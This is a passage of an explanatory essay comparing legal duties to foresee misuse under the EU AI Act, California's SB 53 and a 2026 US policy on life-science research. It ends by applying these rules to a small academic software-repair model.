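The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty to foresee misuse. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, must assess the risks of such misuse and repeat the assessment throughout the system's life. The definition covers kinds of behaviour, so providers don't have to predict particular incidents. But it doesn't obviously cover ingenious misuse by a determined criminal.

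For general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the Act separately requires companies to assess and reduce the risks. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply. Those that sign it agree to write risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, and to run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and abilities. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act in another way.

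Most academic work falls outside these duties. The Act exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally doesn't apply to research and development before a product reaches the market. The threshold for systemic risk is also set at far more compute than a university can afford. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a model of 8 billion parameters on a billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/200,000 of the threshold.

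California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is narrower. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would probably cover almost nothing that a university builds. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Defrauding ten thousand pensioners one at a time would probably not count, because there is no single incident. The law also excludes harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere in much the same form, which amounts to a legal test of marginal risk.

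Of these rules, only the American policy on life-science research of July 2026 was written mainly for academics. It applies to every lead researcher who receives or applies for federal life-science funds, to their institutions and to the funding agencies. According to ASPR, lead researchers must state in writing, before they apply, whether their work could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, and they must keep checking after that. If the work may have become prohibited research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

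That penalty is for failing to recognise a result once it appears, which is easier than predicting it. For prediction, the policy requires less than perfect foresight. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", and outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. This spares researchers from having to consider every far-fetched outcome, but it also ignores severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a pandemic is highly unlikely in the ordinary sense, yet it would justify a great deal of caution.

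The wording has drawn other criticism. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the policy's vagueness will make it less clear what the government will fund. The policy uses "substantial risk" for prohibited research and "could potentially result" for research that needs review, and researchers will have to guess where the boundary lies. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's warning that stopping such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Agencies were due to put the policy into effect in mid-November, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees.

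The policy mostly exempts purely computational work, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. So a university could train a model to design more dangerous viruses without breaking the policy's main prohibition, which would apply only when someone proposed to make such a virus. The policy also doesn't currently cover companies that take no federal money, though CIDRAP notes that a working group will consider rules for privately funded research.

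The five people with the software-repair model would have no duty to foresee misuse under any of these rules. Their model is too small for the European and Californian thresholds, repairing software is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and they don't work with living things. Their funder could still require the planning they did voluntarily by making it a condition of the grant.
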